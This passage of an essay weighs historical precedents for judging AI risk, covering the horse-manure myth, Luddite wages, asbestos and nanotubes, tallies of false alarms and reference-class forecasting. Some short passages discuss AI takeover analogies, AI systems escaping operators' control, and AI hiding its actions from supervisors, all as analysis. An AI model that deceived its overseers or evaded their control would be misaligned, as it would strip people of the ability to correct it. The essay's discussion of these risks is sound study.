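The absence of a pandemic does not by itself make the programme foolish. Nobody could rule one out in March, and a government that did nothing and then faced a repeat of 1918 would have had no excuse. The officials' response to later evidence is harder to defend. The southern hemisphere's winter passed without an outbreak, but the campaign went ahead anyway. Neustadt and May turned Alexander's doubts into a question for any group that has chosen a course of action: what new facts would change your minds? A group that cannot answer is probably no longer using the precedent to think about the present case.

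### The manure that never reached the windows

Listing similarities and differences is useless if the past case never happened. A popular story about needless worry goes like this. In 1894 *The Times* of London predicted that within fifty years nine feet of horse manure would bury every street in the city. Four years later, delegates to the first international conference on urban planning, held in New York, could see no solution and went home after three days instead of ten. Then the motor car arrived and the problem disappeared.

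The story seems to come from *The Great Horse-Manure Crisis of 1894* (2004), an article by the historian Stephen Davies for the Foundation for Economic Education, an American libertarian think tank. Davies gave only the year of the forecast in *The Times* and did not name its writer. But he firmly concluded that people left to themselves usually solve such problems, and that society should reject the "precautionary principle", by which he meant forbidding any technology until someone proves it harmless.

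Other writers repeated the story with small changes. Morris's *From Horse Power to Horsepower* (2007), an article for a transport research magazine, gives 1950 as the predicted date of London's burial in manure, although fifty years from 1894 would be 1944. It also mentions a New Yorker of the 1890s who expected manure to reach third-storey windows by 1930. The Hoover Institution's *My Kingdom For A Renewable Energy Source* credits the free market with solving the problem in about 25 years.

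People who looked for the evidence did not find it. The Attic of Gallimaufry's *Crisis of 1894* (2020), a page on an amateur's website, reports no mention of the panic earlier than Davies's article and no minutes of the conference, although accounts from the time do refer to a planning meeting. Bardi's *The Impossible Battle against Fake News* (2018) points out that Rose Wild, who writes for *The Times*, had reported in 2018 that *The Times* never ran such a headline. The closest match was an article of June 1894 complaining about dust and mud. The historian Lee Jackson explained in an interview carried by the public radio station WFDD that "mud" was a Victorian euphemism and that what lay on London's streets was mostly horse dung. So the article may have been about manure, but it didn't predict that anyone would be buried. 99% Invisible's *The Big Crapple* now carries a note saying that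 an earlier version told the story of the crisis and the conference, and that some details have proved unsubstantiated.

The Attic of Gallimaufry acknowledges that a failed search doesn't prove nobody ever made the forecast. But the newspaper itself could not find the forecast, so anyone who uses the story now ought to produce the article.

The manure problem was real. London had about 300,000 horses in the 1890s, and they dropped about 1,000 tons of dung a day. Morris describes heaps forty and even sixty feet high in New York's vacant lots, and stable owners who had once sold manure to farmers but now had to pay to get rid of it. Flies bred in the dung and carried typhoid. But the history doesn't support Davies's moral very well. In the 1890s Colonel George Waring reorganised New York's street cleaners so successfully that other cities copied him, and electric streetcars replaced many of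 the horses that had pulled passengers. Cars did not outnumber horses in New York traffic until 1912. Jefferson (2024), in *Horse Manure Fake News*, argues that cities usually dealt with the problem through regulation and paid sweepers, well before motor vehicles were everywhere.

Cars did end the nuisance, and inventors deserve some of the credit. But Morris, who accepts the story of the forecast, also notes that governments supplied the roads and the traffic rules. Anyone who takes reassurance from this case has to rely on a nuisance that became bearable because cities hired people to clean it up, while a replacement for the horse was already on sale. That is a much weaker reason to ignore a warning about something else. Bardi, a scientist at the University of Florence, objects to using the story, whose forecast nobody has found, to dismiss every forecast of catastrophe.

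When a precedent seems designed to teach a moral, it is a good idea to find the earliest version of the story and look for its source document. This often takes less than an hour.

### Machines and jobs

"Machines have always made more jobs than they destroyed" is a better argument because it summarises real events. Altman relied on it when he said in New Delhi that people always find new and better things to do. But the summary leaves out a lot, including what happened to the people who lived through the change.

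People who doubt a new technology are often called Luddites, after the English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1817 and whose name now stands for a stupid fear of progress. In *Writings of the Luddites*, a collection of their own writing, Binfield (2004) writes that few groups are more misunderstood. The first Luddites knitted stockings in Nottinghamshire on frames, which were machines. They objected to employers who used wide frames to make large sheets of cheap fabric, then cut the sheets up and sewed the pieces into stockings that fell apart. These employers also hired "colts", workers who had not served the seven-year apprenticeship the law required. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2022) quotes Binfield as saying that the protesters "were totally fine with machines" as long as properly trained and decently paid workers used them to make good products.

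The Luddites' first protests were mild. After a wage agreement broke down in early 1811, small groups slipped into workshops and removed the jack wires from the frames, often hiding the wires in churches, according to History Today's *Yorkshire's Luddites*. This won them nothing, and in March they began smashing frames. Parliament had banned trade unions in 1799, so workers could not lawfully bargain together, and breaking an employer's equipment was one of the few ways left to put pressure on him. Hobsbawm argues in *The machine breakers* that this kind of wrecking implied no special hostility to machines. War with France had also closed export markets, and a bad harvest had made food expensive.

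Describing the Luddites as just trade unionists also oversimplifies them. In Yorkshire, the croppers, who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth with shears weighing forty or fifty pounds, attacked a machine because it mechanised their craft. Some of them murdered a mill owner, William Horsfall.

The cotton industry provides the clearest evidence on whether the Luddites were right to worry about their wages. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) compares what happened when machines took over the industry's two main stages, spinning cotton into yarn and weaving yarn into cloth.

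Early in the eighteenth century, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of labour. By about 1795 machines had cut that to 300 hours. Some hand spinners lost their work, but cheap yarn created a huge demand for weavers, and weaving was easy to learn and could be done at home. Between about 1780 and 1800 a handloom weaver could reportedly earn 40 shillings for a four-day week. Protests against the spinning machines faded after 1779. The historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond, quoted by Acemoglu and Johnson, wrote that this led many economists to expect machinery to be "a similarly painless process in every case".

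Then factory owners brought in the power loom. Handloom weavers' weekly pay fell from 240 pence in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820, and its buying power more than halved. Witnesses told a parliamentary committee that a week's earnings bought on average 281 pounds of food around 1800, but only 103 pounds by the early 1820s. Factories could not take in the weavers as weaving had taken in the spinners, because by 1820 they employed only about 11,000 people at power looms, while some 240,000 still wove by hand.

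The economist David Ricardo had been one of the optimists. He told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour, but two years later he added a chapter to his main book saying he had changed his mind. In a letter that year he wrote that nobody would want to hire workers if machines could do everything workers did. Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress probably persuaded him, although no document proves it.

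Spinning and weaving were mechanized in the same industry, in the same towns, within one generation. It is hard to imagine a closer precedent, yet people who expected the second change to go like the first were badly wrong. Machines had taken over spinning but left the next stage, weaving, to be done by hand. After the power loom, no later stage was big enough to employ the weavers.

Anyone who said in 1820 that machines had made more jobs in cotton would have been right. More people worked in the industry than ever, with employment rising from 274,000 in 1806 to well over 300,000 in 1820, but their average real pay fell by about half.

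### How long the gains took

Allen (2009), in *Engels’ pause*, asks the same question about the whole British economy. He compares output per worker with real wages, meaning wages adjusted for changes in prices:

| Period | Growth in output per worker | Growth in real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | 46% | 12% |
| 1840–1900 | 90% | 123% |

Allen named the first period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845, around the time the pause was ending. In his account, new technology raised the demand for capital, which raised profits. Owners saved and invested much of that income, and once there was enough capital to go with the new methods, wages began to keep pace with productivity. He finds no growth in real wages between 1800 and 1830, so someone who started work in 1800 could have spent most of their working life without the gains that eventually came.

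Many writers on AI have taken this pause as a warning, and it needs as much checking as the reassuring version. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, rechecked the figures using newer data. He estimates that output per worker grew 39% from 1780 to 1840, and notes that Allen's own index of living costs gives wage growth of 18%. These figures still leave a gap between output and wage growth, but a much smaller one.

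Crafts also disputes Allen's account of how income was divided. Allen estimates that labour's share of national income fell from 56% in 1800 to 44% in 1860, whereas Crafts estimates that it rose slightly, to 60%. The difference comes largely from the prices used to adjust wages. Cotton cloth and other factory goods became much cheaper, but workers spent their wages mostly on other things. Wages therefore lagged behind output when adjusted for the prices of what workers bought, but roughly kept up when adjusted for the prices of what the country produced. On the second measure, employers were not taking a growing share of income. The population was also growing about three times as fast as before. Crafts estimates that in earlier centuries this would have cut real wages by about a quarter by 1820, so even a small rise was a good result by comparison. He concludes that economists who want a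 historical example of labour-saving technology badly hurting labour's share "must look elsewhere".

His criticism doesn't undermine the evidence for the weavers' collapse, which comes from separate wage records rather than national averages. But it does weaken the claim that the Industrial Revolution shows what AI will do to workers in general. The record supports a more conditional conclusion. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that automation raises wages when it comes with new tasks for people or enough hiring in related work, and when workers have the power to claim part of the gain.

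### The press and the wars

Senator Hawley also left out part of the printing press's history. The press brought large gains. In *Information Technology and Economic Change* (2011), Jeremiah Dittmar found that European cities where printers set up in the late 1400s grew far faster over the next century than similar cities without a press, although they had not been growing faster before.

Printers also helped Martin Luther's followers spread their message faster than the Church could suppress it. Jared Rubin (2014), in *Printing and Protestants*, estimated that a city with a press by 1500 was at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. Catholics and Protestants fought over the division for more than a century. In 1631, during the Thirty Years' War, soldiers sacked the Protestant city of Magdeburg and killed about 20,000 people. Printing was not the only cause of that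 war, since princes had their own reasons to fight, and many people would count the Reformation among printing's benefits. Still, the first two centuries of printing were violent, so anyone who calls AI a printing press moment should say which parts of that history they think apply to AI.

### Asbestos and the nanotube

A carbon nanotube is a cylinder of carbon atoms, very strong and thousands of times thinner than a human hair. As companies began making nanotubes in quantity in the early 2000s, people worried about nanotechnology were comparing it to many things, including genetically modified crops. The historian Patrick McCray surveys these comparisons in *Regulating Nanotechnology Via Analogy, Pt. 2* and thinks the one with asbestos was more useful. He writes that some nanotubes are long and thin like asbestos fibres, and that the resemblance prompted a good deal of research into whether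 they were poisonous in the same way.

In *Regulating Nanotechnology Via Analogy, Pt. 1*, McCray recalls a distinction that the historian Bruce Mazlish drew in 1965, when NASA wanted to know what it could learn from railways about the space programme. Mazlish thought that an analogy can work both as a myth, which gives people meaning and emotional security, and as a model, a claim that two things are built or behave in related ways. The asbestos comparison was alarming as a myth, but it was also a precise model.

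By the time nanotubes came along, toxicologists understood fairly well why asbestos is so dangerous. In the 1970s Mearl Stanton and his colleagues at the US National Cancer Institute had placed many kinds of fibre against the lining of rats' lungs and found that long, thin fibres caused tumours whatever they were made of. According to the explanation that developed from this work, thin fibres travel deep into the lungs, and some reach the lining around the lungs. Durable fibres stay there because the body can't dissolve them. The immune cells that normally swallow foreign particles can't fully surround a long fibre, so they keep failing and releasing chemicals that inflame the tissue. Over decades this can lead to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining.

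That explanation doesn't depend on asbestos being a mineral, so if it is right, long, durable carbon tubes should do the same damage and short or tangled ones should not. Poland and colleagues (2008) tested this prediction in *Carbon nanotubes introduced into the abdominal cavity of mice show asbestos-like pathogenicity in a pilot study*. They chose the abdomen because its lining is the same kind of tissue as the lining around the lungs. They injected groups of mice with long nanotubes, short or tangled nanotubes, long or short asbestos fibres, or carbon black, a sooty carbon powder with no fibres. After a day they washed out the cavity and counted inflammatory cells, and after a week they looked for granulomas, small lumps of immune cells that form around material the body can't remove.

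The long nanotubes caused inflammation and granulomas, much as the long asbestos did. The short and tangled nanotubes, the short asbestos and the carbon black caused little or no reaction. Because both the harmful and the harmless groups included carbon, length could explain the difference but chemistry could not.

The researchers acknowledged clear limits to the experiment, which was a small pilot study in mice. Because they injected the nanotubes, it did not show whether people who breathe them at work would get enough of them into the lining of their lungs to matter. A week is also far too short for cancer to develop, so they had found an early step toward mesothelioma, not the disease itself.

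In 2014 the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, classified one long, stiff type of nanotube, called MWCNT-7, as possibly carcinogenic to humans, mainly because it had caused tumours in rats and mice. It judged the evidence on other types too limited to classify them. *Lung carcinogenicity of inhaled multi-walled carbon nanotube in rats* (Kasai et al., 2016) reported that rats exposed to airborne MWCNT-7 for two years developed lung cancers but no mesothelioma. European Union regulators later listed a wider group of nanotubes, defined by diameter and length, as presumed human carcinogens. The precedent pointed researchers towards a real hazard but did not predict its exact form, which they learned only through testing.

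These experiments support the general rule that a precedent is only as strong as the mechanism the two cases share. Before 2008, the asbestos comparison gave people a good reason to run an experiment and to keep workers from inhaling the dust in the meantime, but it could not show that nanotubes cause disease. The mechanism can also be a reason for reassurance. A manufacturer of short, tangled tubes has a better argument for their safety than "most new materials turn out to be safe", because the tubes lack the feature that made asbestos dangerous. The argument is still incomplete, since short tubes might do harm in some other way.

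Applying the rule to AI means turning a comparison into a testable claim. Altman's point about Photoshop depends on people becoming harder to fool after they have seen convincing fakes. Researchers could show volunteers AI fakes, explain the trick, and check a month later whether they are better at spotting new ones and whether they have also stopped believing genuine pictures. If the volunteers don't become more suspicious, or their suspicion doesn't help, the history of Photoshop offers little reassurance about AI fakes.

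A precedent may still have some value when nobody knows the mechanism behind it. Doctors were right to prescribe aspirin for decades before anyone could explain how it relieved pain, because it had worked in so many patients. A long run of similar outcomes suggests a common cause, even if nobody can name it. People who dismiss warnings about new technology often argue this way, citing a list of past panics.

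## Counting past alarms without being misled by the count

Lists of past panics often start with Socrates, who thought that writing would weaken people's memories, and continue through novels, trains and television to the current worry. *How Humanity Has Always Feared Change*, an editorial about AI, runs from the invention of writing through the Industrial Revolution to satellite navigation. The full argument is that people feared each of these things and were wrong every time, that the new fear is of the same kind, and that it is therefore probably wrong too.

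A long record is some evidence, as it was with aspirin, and some writers draw only a modest conclusion from it. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* points out that people worried about privacy when portable cameras appeared and later got used to them, and suggests that some present worries about AI may fade in the same way.

The weak point in a count of past false alarms is usually the claim that people were wrong. Socrates may well have been right that writing would weaken memory, since few people can now recite a long poem from memory, but most people think writing was worth the loss. Victorians who feared train crashes were right too. In 1889 runaway carriages at Armagh, in Ireland, killed about 80 people, and within months Parliament made better brakes and signalling compulsory. Cars no longer frighten many people, yet the World Health Organization estimates that road crashes kill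 about 1.2 million people a year.

People also stop worrying for reasons that have little to do with the danger. According to *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous*, a psychology paper, personal experience with a new technology makes people less likely to believe it corrupts the young. Complaints about the printing press, such as Conrad Gessner's in 1565, mostly came while printing was still fairly new. Familiarity could reduce worry whether the technology was harmless or people had just got used to the harm.

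### How a panic ends

*The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), by the Cambridge psychologist Amy Orben, gives a much more careful version of this history. Orben begins with Mary Preston, an American paediatrician who studied hundreds of children aged 6 to 16. In 1941, Preston reported that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema, and compared them to alcoholics. The number of radio sets in the United States had grown from 6,000 in 1922 to 44 million in 1940. Orben remarks that many parents today would be delighted if their children swapped their phones for radio plays.

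She names the cycle after Sisyphus, whom the gods condemned to push a boulder uphill forever. It begins when the public becomes worried about a new technology, often because people assume that it affects every child in the same way. Politicians take up the worry, which earns them headlines as defenders of children, and leave scientists to find answers. The scientists have no general theory to carry over from the last technology, so they ask the same basic questions again. Before they have useful results, another technology arrives and the public starts worrying about that instead.

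Orben criticizes wasted research and slow policy. She does not conclude that earlier fears were all groundless or that present ones are. She writes that if nobody has invented a seriously harmful technology yet, it is "just a matter of time", and she wants researchers to be able to spot one quickly. She also thinks the past is often too different from the future to predict what a new technology will do. ITIF, a Washington think tank, introduced her work in its podcast episode *Technology Panic Attacks, From Radio to Social Media, With Amy Orben* (2020) with the much cruder claim that generations of "fear mongers" have blamed technology for society's ills.

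Her account of how panics end is a problem for anyone who treats past panics as a list of errors. She says most end because a newer technology distracts people, and evidence rarely calms them. So the end of the radio panic doesn't show that anybody found out whether Preston was right. Some other cases have better evidence. After the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency in 1954, lawmakers restricted them, but teenage aggression remained a serious problem, which is a fair reason to doubt that comics were the main cause.

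People who wait to see whether a fear fades may also lose their best chance to act if the fear turns out to be justified. Orben cites David Collingridge, who argued in 1980 that by the time a technology's bad effects are obvious, society has usually adapted to it so thoroughly that controlling it is slow and expensive.

### Twenty-six alarms, all judged false

In a study of global warming, Kesten Green, of the University of South Australia, and Scott Armstrong, a forecasting expert at the University of Pennsylvania, tried to replace the casual list with a systematic one. They searched the literature and asked experts for earlier cases of widespread alarm about serious harm that people could avert only at great cost. *The Global Warming Alarm* (Green, 2011), an unpublished manuscript, reports that this produced 71 suggestions. They kept the 26 that met three conditions: people had forecast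 a human catastrophe caused by human effects on the physical environment; experts, politicians and the media had endorsed the forecast; and somebody had called for strong action.

They judged that all 26 forecasts were wrong, and that government action had done harm in 20 of the 23 cases where governments acted. *Research on Forecasting for the Manmade Global Warming Alarm* (Armstrong, Green and Soon, 2011) presented the same figures to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives and recommended that the government stop funding research on climate change. Green also used the cases to dismiss global warming in a PJ Media opinion piece, *Past Alarmism and the Future of Manmade Global Warming* (2011).

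The list includes Malthus on famine and several scares that did come to little, but surprisingly it also includes lead in petrol, tobacco smoke, acid rain, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and "Asbestos and lung disease". Asbestos was not a false alarm, because its fibres damage the lining of the lungs. Lead wasn't one either. As refiners took it out of petrol, the average level in Americans' blood fell by more than three quarters in little over a decade.

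The problem is mostly in the scoring. Nothing in the three criteria required an alarm to be false, and Green and Armstrong deliberately asked people who believed in global warming for suggestions. But they scored the cases themselves, giving +1 for an accurate forecast, 0 for little or no effect and −1 for an effect in the wrong direction. In *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2013) checked the two cases he knew about. He had worked on radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses and causes lung cancer. Green and Armstrong had given the radon warnings −1, and he asked whether they were claiming that radon saves lives. They had also given −1 to the claim that power lines cause cancer, which he thought should be 0. A reader of his blog noticed that they had not given any alarm +1.

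Another reason for doubt is that Armstrong and colleagues state that they had already concluded that concern about warming came from an "anti-scientific political movement" before they used the analogies to forecast what would become of that movement. They called the findings preliminary and had posted short descriptions of only nine of the cases. In his opinion piece, Green also used a looser standard, counting an alarm as false if the remedies did more harm than the problem. That is a judgement about policy, and a government can respond badly to an accurate warning. The world has kept warming since, and the ten years to 2024 were the ten warmest on record.

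### Eighty-eight claims, four confirmed

The European Environment Agency came to the opposite conclusion from a much longer list. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the agency's 2013 report on early warnings, Hansen and Tickner tested the common complaint that cautious governments keep regulating dangers that don't exist. The chapter builds on a 2007 paper they wrote with Martin Krayer von Krauss. They collected 88 cases that somebody had described as needless regulation, mostly from a handful of books and articles by critics, and compared each with the scientific evidence. They looked first for reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then for reviews by national agencies, and then for journal articles.

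To count as a false alarm, a case had to meet two conditions. Regulators had to have acted against a suspected risk, and later evidence had to give at least "high confidence", which they put at 67% or more, that the risk was not there. They sorted the cases like this:

| Judgement | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
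| Regulators never acted | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in bacon |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The figure of four in 88 is correct. Besides swine flu, the confirmed cases were the warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, the long American reluctance to let companies sterilise food with radiation, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case the previous year's blight returned just as severely. Some of these mistakes were reasonable when officials made them. Saccharin causes bladder cancer in rats, and nobody could have known in 1977 that the mechanism probably doesn't work in people.

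The definition makes the number small, though. The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism is on the list, and large studies have found no link. Hansen and Tickner did not count it, because no regulator restricted the vaccine. That makes sense if the question is whether governments regulate too much. But the claim was a false alarm in the ordinary sense, a warning of harm that would not have come even if nobody had acted, and it frightened many parents away from vaccination. The category of alarms that regulators did not act on also contains the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured thousands of women, so regulators' inaction doesn't show whether an alarm was true.

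Four in 88 is the share of supposed false alarms that really were false, not the share of all alarms that are false. It is a good reason to be sceptical when someone calls an alarm false, but it doesn't show how common false alarms are, because neither of the agency's volumes of case studies sampled alarms in general. BusinessGreen's *Evidence backs greater role for environmental 'precautionary principle'* therefore went too far when it described scientists' early alarms about new technologies as "rarely false". Hansen and Tickner also go too far when they conclude that false alarms are few compared with missed dangers. The first volume, published in 2001, consisted entirely of missed dangers, and its editors had asked industry for examples of needless precaution without receiving a suitable one.

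Asbestos, acid rain, damage to the ozone layer, radon, mercury in fish and second-hand smoke appear in both counts. Armstrong and colleagues judged all six alarms incorrect, while Hansen and Tickner classed all six as real risks.

### When a warning works

Several of these warnings are hard to score because people heeded them. In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed in Montreal to cut the chemicals responsible. The worst never happened, so someone counting carelessly could list the episode as a false alarm. A NASA team led by Paul Newman calculated in 2009 that without any controls, about two thirds of the ozone layer would have been gone by 2065.

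The "millennium bug" is a harder case. Many old computer programs stored the year as two digits, and engineers feared that on 1 January 2000 they would mistake it for 1900 and fail. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs. Very little went wrong, and many people decided that the experts had raised a false alarm. But some of the bugs were real. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them got wrong results from a screening test for Down's syndrome. Critics point out that Italy and South Korea prepared much less than the United States and also had few problems. That may be partly because they relied less on old software or benefited from foreign suppliers' repairs. It seems likely that the danger was real and that some of the money was wasted.

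Judging such a case means estimating what would have happened if nobody had acted, using evidence such as a model of the process or a country that did nothing. By this test, swine flu was a false alarm. The virus never reappeared, even in countries that had vaccinated nobody, so the vaccine cannot have stopped it.

True warnings can also disappear from a list because people stop calling them alarms. Once doctors had confirmed what asbestos does, the early warnings became part of medical history. Hansen and Tickner found their cases by searching for phrases such as "health scares" and "false alarms", which was sensible for their purpose. But searches for panics mostly turn up panics, and searches for ignored warnings mostly turn up disasters. Some listed alarms may never have been raised, such as the forecast about horse manure.

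### Disasters that leave no one to count them

A list of past dangers cannot include one that killed everybody. In a 2010 paper on natural catastrophes such as asteroid impacts and giant volcanic eruptions, Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called the resulting gap in the record an "anthropic shadow". If a large enough catastrophe had happened in the recent past, nobody would be here to study its traces. They argued that people will therefore always see a fairly quiet recent history, and may underestimate the danger if they treat it as a representative sample.

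Suppose there are 1,000 inhabited planets, and each has a 50% chance of being destroyed in each era. After three eras, about 125 are left. The inhabitants of all 125 look back on a perfect safety record, though their chance of surviving the next era is still 50%.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that the shadow does not create this kind of bias. If we add another 1,000 planets on which no catastrophe ever happens, 1,000 safe planets and 125 dangerous ones remain after three eras. Someone who knows only that their own planet has survived should then think it is probably one of the safe ones. Survival is therefore evidence of safety, because it is less likely on dangerous planets. The disagreement depends partly on whether people may treat their own existence as evidence, which philosophers have debated for decades.

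Humanity's survival so far is weak evidence about a new technology, even if Thomas is right, because it covers only the technologies that people have already built. Smaller events may be more informative. Gelman thinks that people can learn about rare events by extrapolating from their precursors, as someone might estimate the chance of a tied election by counting close ones. For AI, the equivalent would be to count the times a system escaped its operators' control in some minor way and see whether they are becoming more frequent or more serious.

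### Cases chosen because they went badly

In January 2026 the economist James Miller published *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, a list with the opposite bias, which he wrote with extensive help from AI. It describes thirteen ways superintelligence could go wrong and matches each with past cases in which something similar "already caused serious harm". He cites Cortés in Mexico, Pizarro in Peru and the Normans in England to show how a small but more capable group can take over a larger society. He compares a system that seizes resources to a tumour, which redirects the body's blood supply to itself and evades the immune system.

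Miller wants to show that worries about superintelligence extend patterns people have already seen, and he can fairly choose his cases for that purpose. Pizarro's conquest of the Incas is enough to answer a sceptic who says that a few hundred outsiders could never overpower an empire. One reader called the essay a go-to reference on how an AI could take over.

Miller's cases cannot show how often invaders prevail, because he included only those that ended badly for the invaded. In 1528, Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida with Spanish weapons and horses and marched inland with about 300 men, of whom four survived. Miller also mentions rabbits in Australia and brown tree snakes in Guam as invaders that overran an ecosystem. Ecologists have a rough rule that about one introduced species in ten establishes itself, and about one in ten of those becomes a pest. These rates vary a lot between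 groups of animals and plants, but someone who had read only about rabbits would greatly overestimate them.

Miller writes that revolutionary movements "almost always" discover that they must grab power, and that advanced systems will "inevitably" work out the same logic. To support "almost always", he would have to include the movements that settled for a reform or gave up power after an election. Those cases don't show that he is wrong about AI, since a superintelligence might have a much larger advantage than Pizarro had. But that argument depends on what a superintelligence could do, and the number of past conquests doesn't strengthen it.

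### Choosing the reference class

Even an honest count depends on which cases are included. Forecasters take what psychologists call the outside view when they set aside the details of a case and start from the record of similar ones. Daniel Kahneman, who developed the idea with Amos Tversky, liked to describe his own failure to do this. He was in a group that expected to finish writing a school textbook in about two years. When he asked a member who knew of similar groups how they had done, the member admitted that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken at least seven years. Kahneman's group continued anyway and took eight years to finish.

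That worked because textbook projects resemble one another and everybody agrees on what a textbook is. In 2008, on Overcoming Bias, the blog they then shared, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about whether the same approach works for AI. Hanson chose the great accelerations of economic growth as his reference class. By his estimates, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 900 years or so under farming, and every 15 years under industry. He thought that after another jump of the same size, the economy would double in somewhere between a week and a month. He also expected the gains to spread across many firms and countries, as they had before, so no single project would leave the rest of the world behind.

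Yudkowsky accepted the outside view for familiar questions, such as when students will finish their essays. He thought that AI lacked suitable precedents, because farming and industry had not changed the human brain, whereas an AI might redesign its own mind. He expected this to let one system improve extremely fast. He did draw on other past cases, such as the small differences in brain design that gave humans so much more power than chimpanzees.

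People still make the same objections. In the discussion of *While I've written on this many times before*, a later restatement of Hanson's position, one reader complained that three transitions are too few to predict how long the next will take. A reader of *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* mocked the choice of trend by proposing a 200-million-year cycle of extinctions, after which burrowing rodents are due to take over the surface. The same reader usefully suggested trusting a trend more if a rough account of the mechanism leads to a similar answer. This is the test for a single precedent, applied to a whole set of precedents.

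In his 2021 post *Taboo "Outside View"*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo complained that the phrase had come to mean too many things. People used it for counting similar cases, but also for extending a trend, deferring to experts, and distrusting anything that sounds strange. Researchers had good evidence that counting similar cases improves forecasts, and people were treating the other methods as equally well supported. He suggested dropping the phrase and naming the method. "The outside view is that AI will be fine" then becomes something like "I counted these forty technologies, and none of them caused a catastrophe", and others can question the choice of those forty.

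In a comment on the forum post *I don't get it, seriously I do not understand*, the writer argues from a very large reference class: people predicted harm from hundreds or thousands of technologies and nearly always exaggerated, so alarm about AI will very probably prove wrong too. The writer rightly adds that everything depends on whether AI is special compared with other technologies, but that question has to be asked about a particular harm. Radio, comics and television are a reasonable reference class for the worry that chatbots will make teenagers anxious or violent, but a very poor one for the worry that people will lose control of a superintelligence, because parents and paediatricians never feared that a radio would resist being switched off.

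It helps to try several reference classes before settling on one. For the fear of losing control, these might be new technologies in general, warnings from a technology's own developers, and encounters between groups of very different ability. If the feared outcome is about equally common in each class, the choice hardly matters, but if its frequency ranges from almost never to quite often, no single class deserves much confidence and it is more sensible to report the whole range.

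### Working through the numbers

The numbers below are illustrations, not estimates of the danger from AI. They show how much we can learn from a record of past alarms and how to use what we learn.

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for estimating how likely something is to happen next time from how often it has happened so far. If it has happened *s* times in *n* cases, the chance that it happens next is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The rule assumes that the cases are alike and independent, and that a person considers every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely before seeing any cases.

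With no disasters in 10 past cases, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of disaster in the next case at 1/12, or about 8%. With none in 100, it gives 1/102, or about 1%. A clean record therefore lowers the estimate but never takes it to zero, and a short record doesn't lower it very far. Adding cases in which the disaster could not have happened makes the estimate misleading. Counting bicycles, novels and a thousand kitchen gadgets would lower it to about 0.1% without providing any evidence about superintelligence.

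The estimate depends as much on how past alarms are scored as on how many are listed. If all 26 alarms on Green and Armstrong's list were false, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1/28 chance, or about 4%, that the next such alarm is true. If the six that Hansen and Tickner class as real risks were true, the chance is 7/28, or 25%.

A base rate is only a starting estimate, which should be revised in light of evidence about the particular case. Suppose that 5% of alarms are true, so that out of every 2,000 alarms, 100 are true and 1,900 are false. Suppose too that a certain test result turns up for half of the true alarms but only 5% of the false ones. It will then turn up for 50 true alarms and 95 false ones, so someone who sees that result should put the chance that the alarm is true at 50 in 145, or about 34%.

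The alarm is still more likely to be false than true, but its chance of being true is nearly seven times what it was. Most fears about new materials may prove unfounded, for example, but that record mattered much less for carbon nanotubes once long ones inflamed the tissue of mice as asbestos does. For AI, the comparable evidence might be a test in which a system hides what it is doing from its supervisors. How much that should raise concern depends on how often harmless systems would do the same, which researchers have to find out by testing them.

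People can be right to act on an alarm that is probably false. If there is a 5% chance of losing 1,000, the average loss is 50, so a precaution that costs 10 and prevents the loss is worth taking. Somebody who takes it for twenty such alarms will spend 200 and on average avoid one loss of 1,000, though the other nineteen precautions will look silly afterwards. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse compares this to a smoke detector, which people rightly set to go off for burnt toast because missing a fire would be much worse.

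At these figures, however, the precaution is worth its cost only if it removes at least a fifth of the risk. If the chance of the loss is only 1 in 102, the average loss is a little under 10, and the same precaution is not quite worth taking. Precautions can also do harm, as the swine flu vaccine did. In the discussion of *This time is always different*, a post on Hanson's blog, someone objects that a committee able to pause AI worldwide would need frighteningly large powers. Another objection there is that people learn about AI mostly by using it, so they would learn little during a pause. The committee's powers and the lost learning both count as costs of a pause, and they may come to far more than 10.

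The calculation also becomes unreliable when the possible loss is enormous. If the loss is the death of everyone on Earth, almost any precaution seems worthwhile, even against a danger with a made-up probability of one in a billion. Anyone who uses the calculation for superintelligence therefore has to defend the probability with evidence about how AI systems work and how quickly they are improving.

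## Forecasting from earlier technologies: is AI a normal one?

The Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan have made the most developed forecast of AI from past technologies. Their April 2025 paper, *AI as Normal Technology*, compares AI to electricity and the internet. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool, that people can stay in control of it, and that its largest effects will take decades to arrive. The word doesn't mean minor, since they also count electricity as normal. They contrast this view with the belief that AI will soon become superintelligent and behave like a separate species.

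### Forty years for the electric motor

The forecast depends on separating stages that people tend to lump together as AI progress. Researchers invent methods, such as the large language model, and companies turn them into products. People and firms then decide whether to use the products, and the use spreads through the economy, which can require new routines, training and sometimes laws. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that methods have improved quickly, but they think the later stages have their own limits on how fast they can go and produce most of the benefits and harms.

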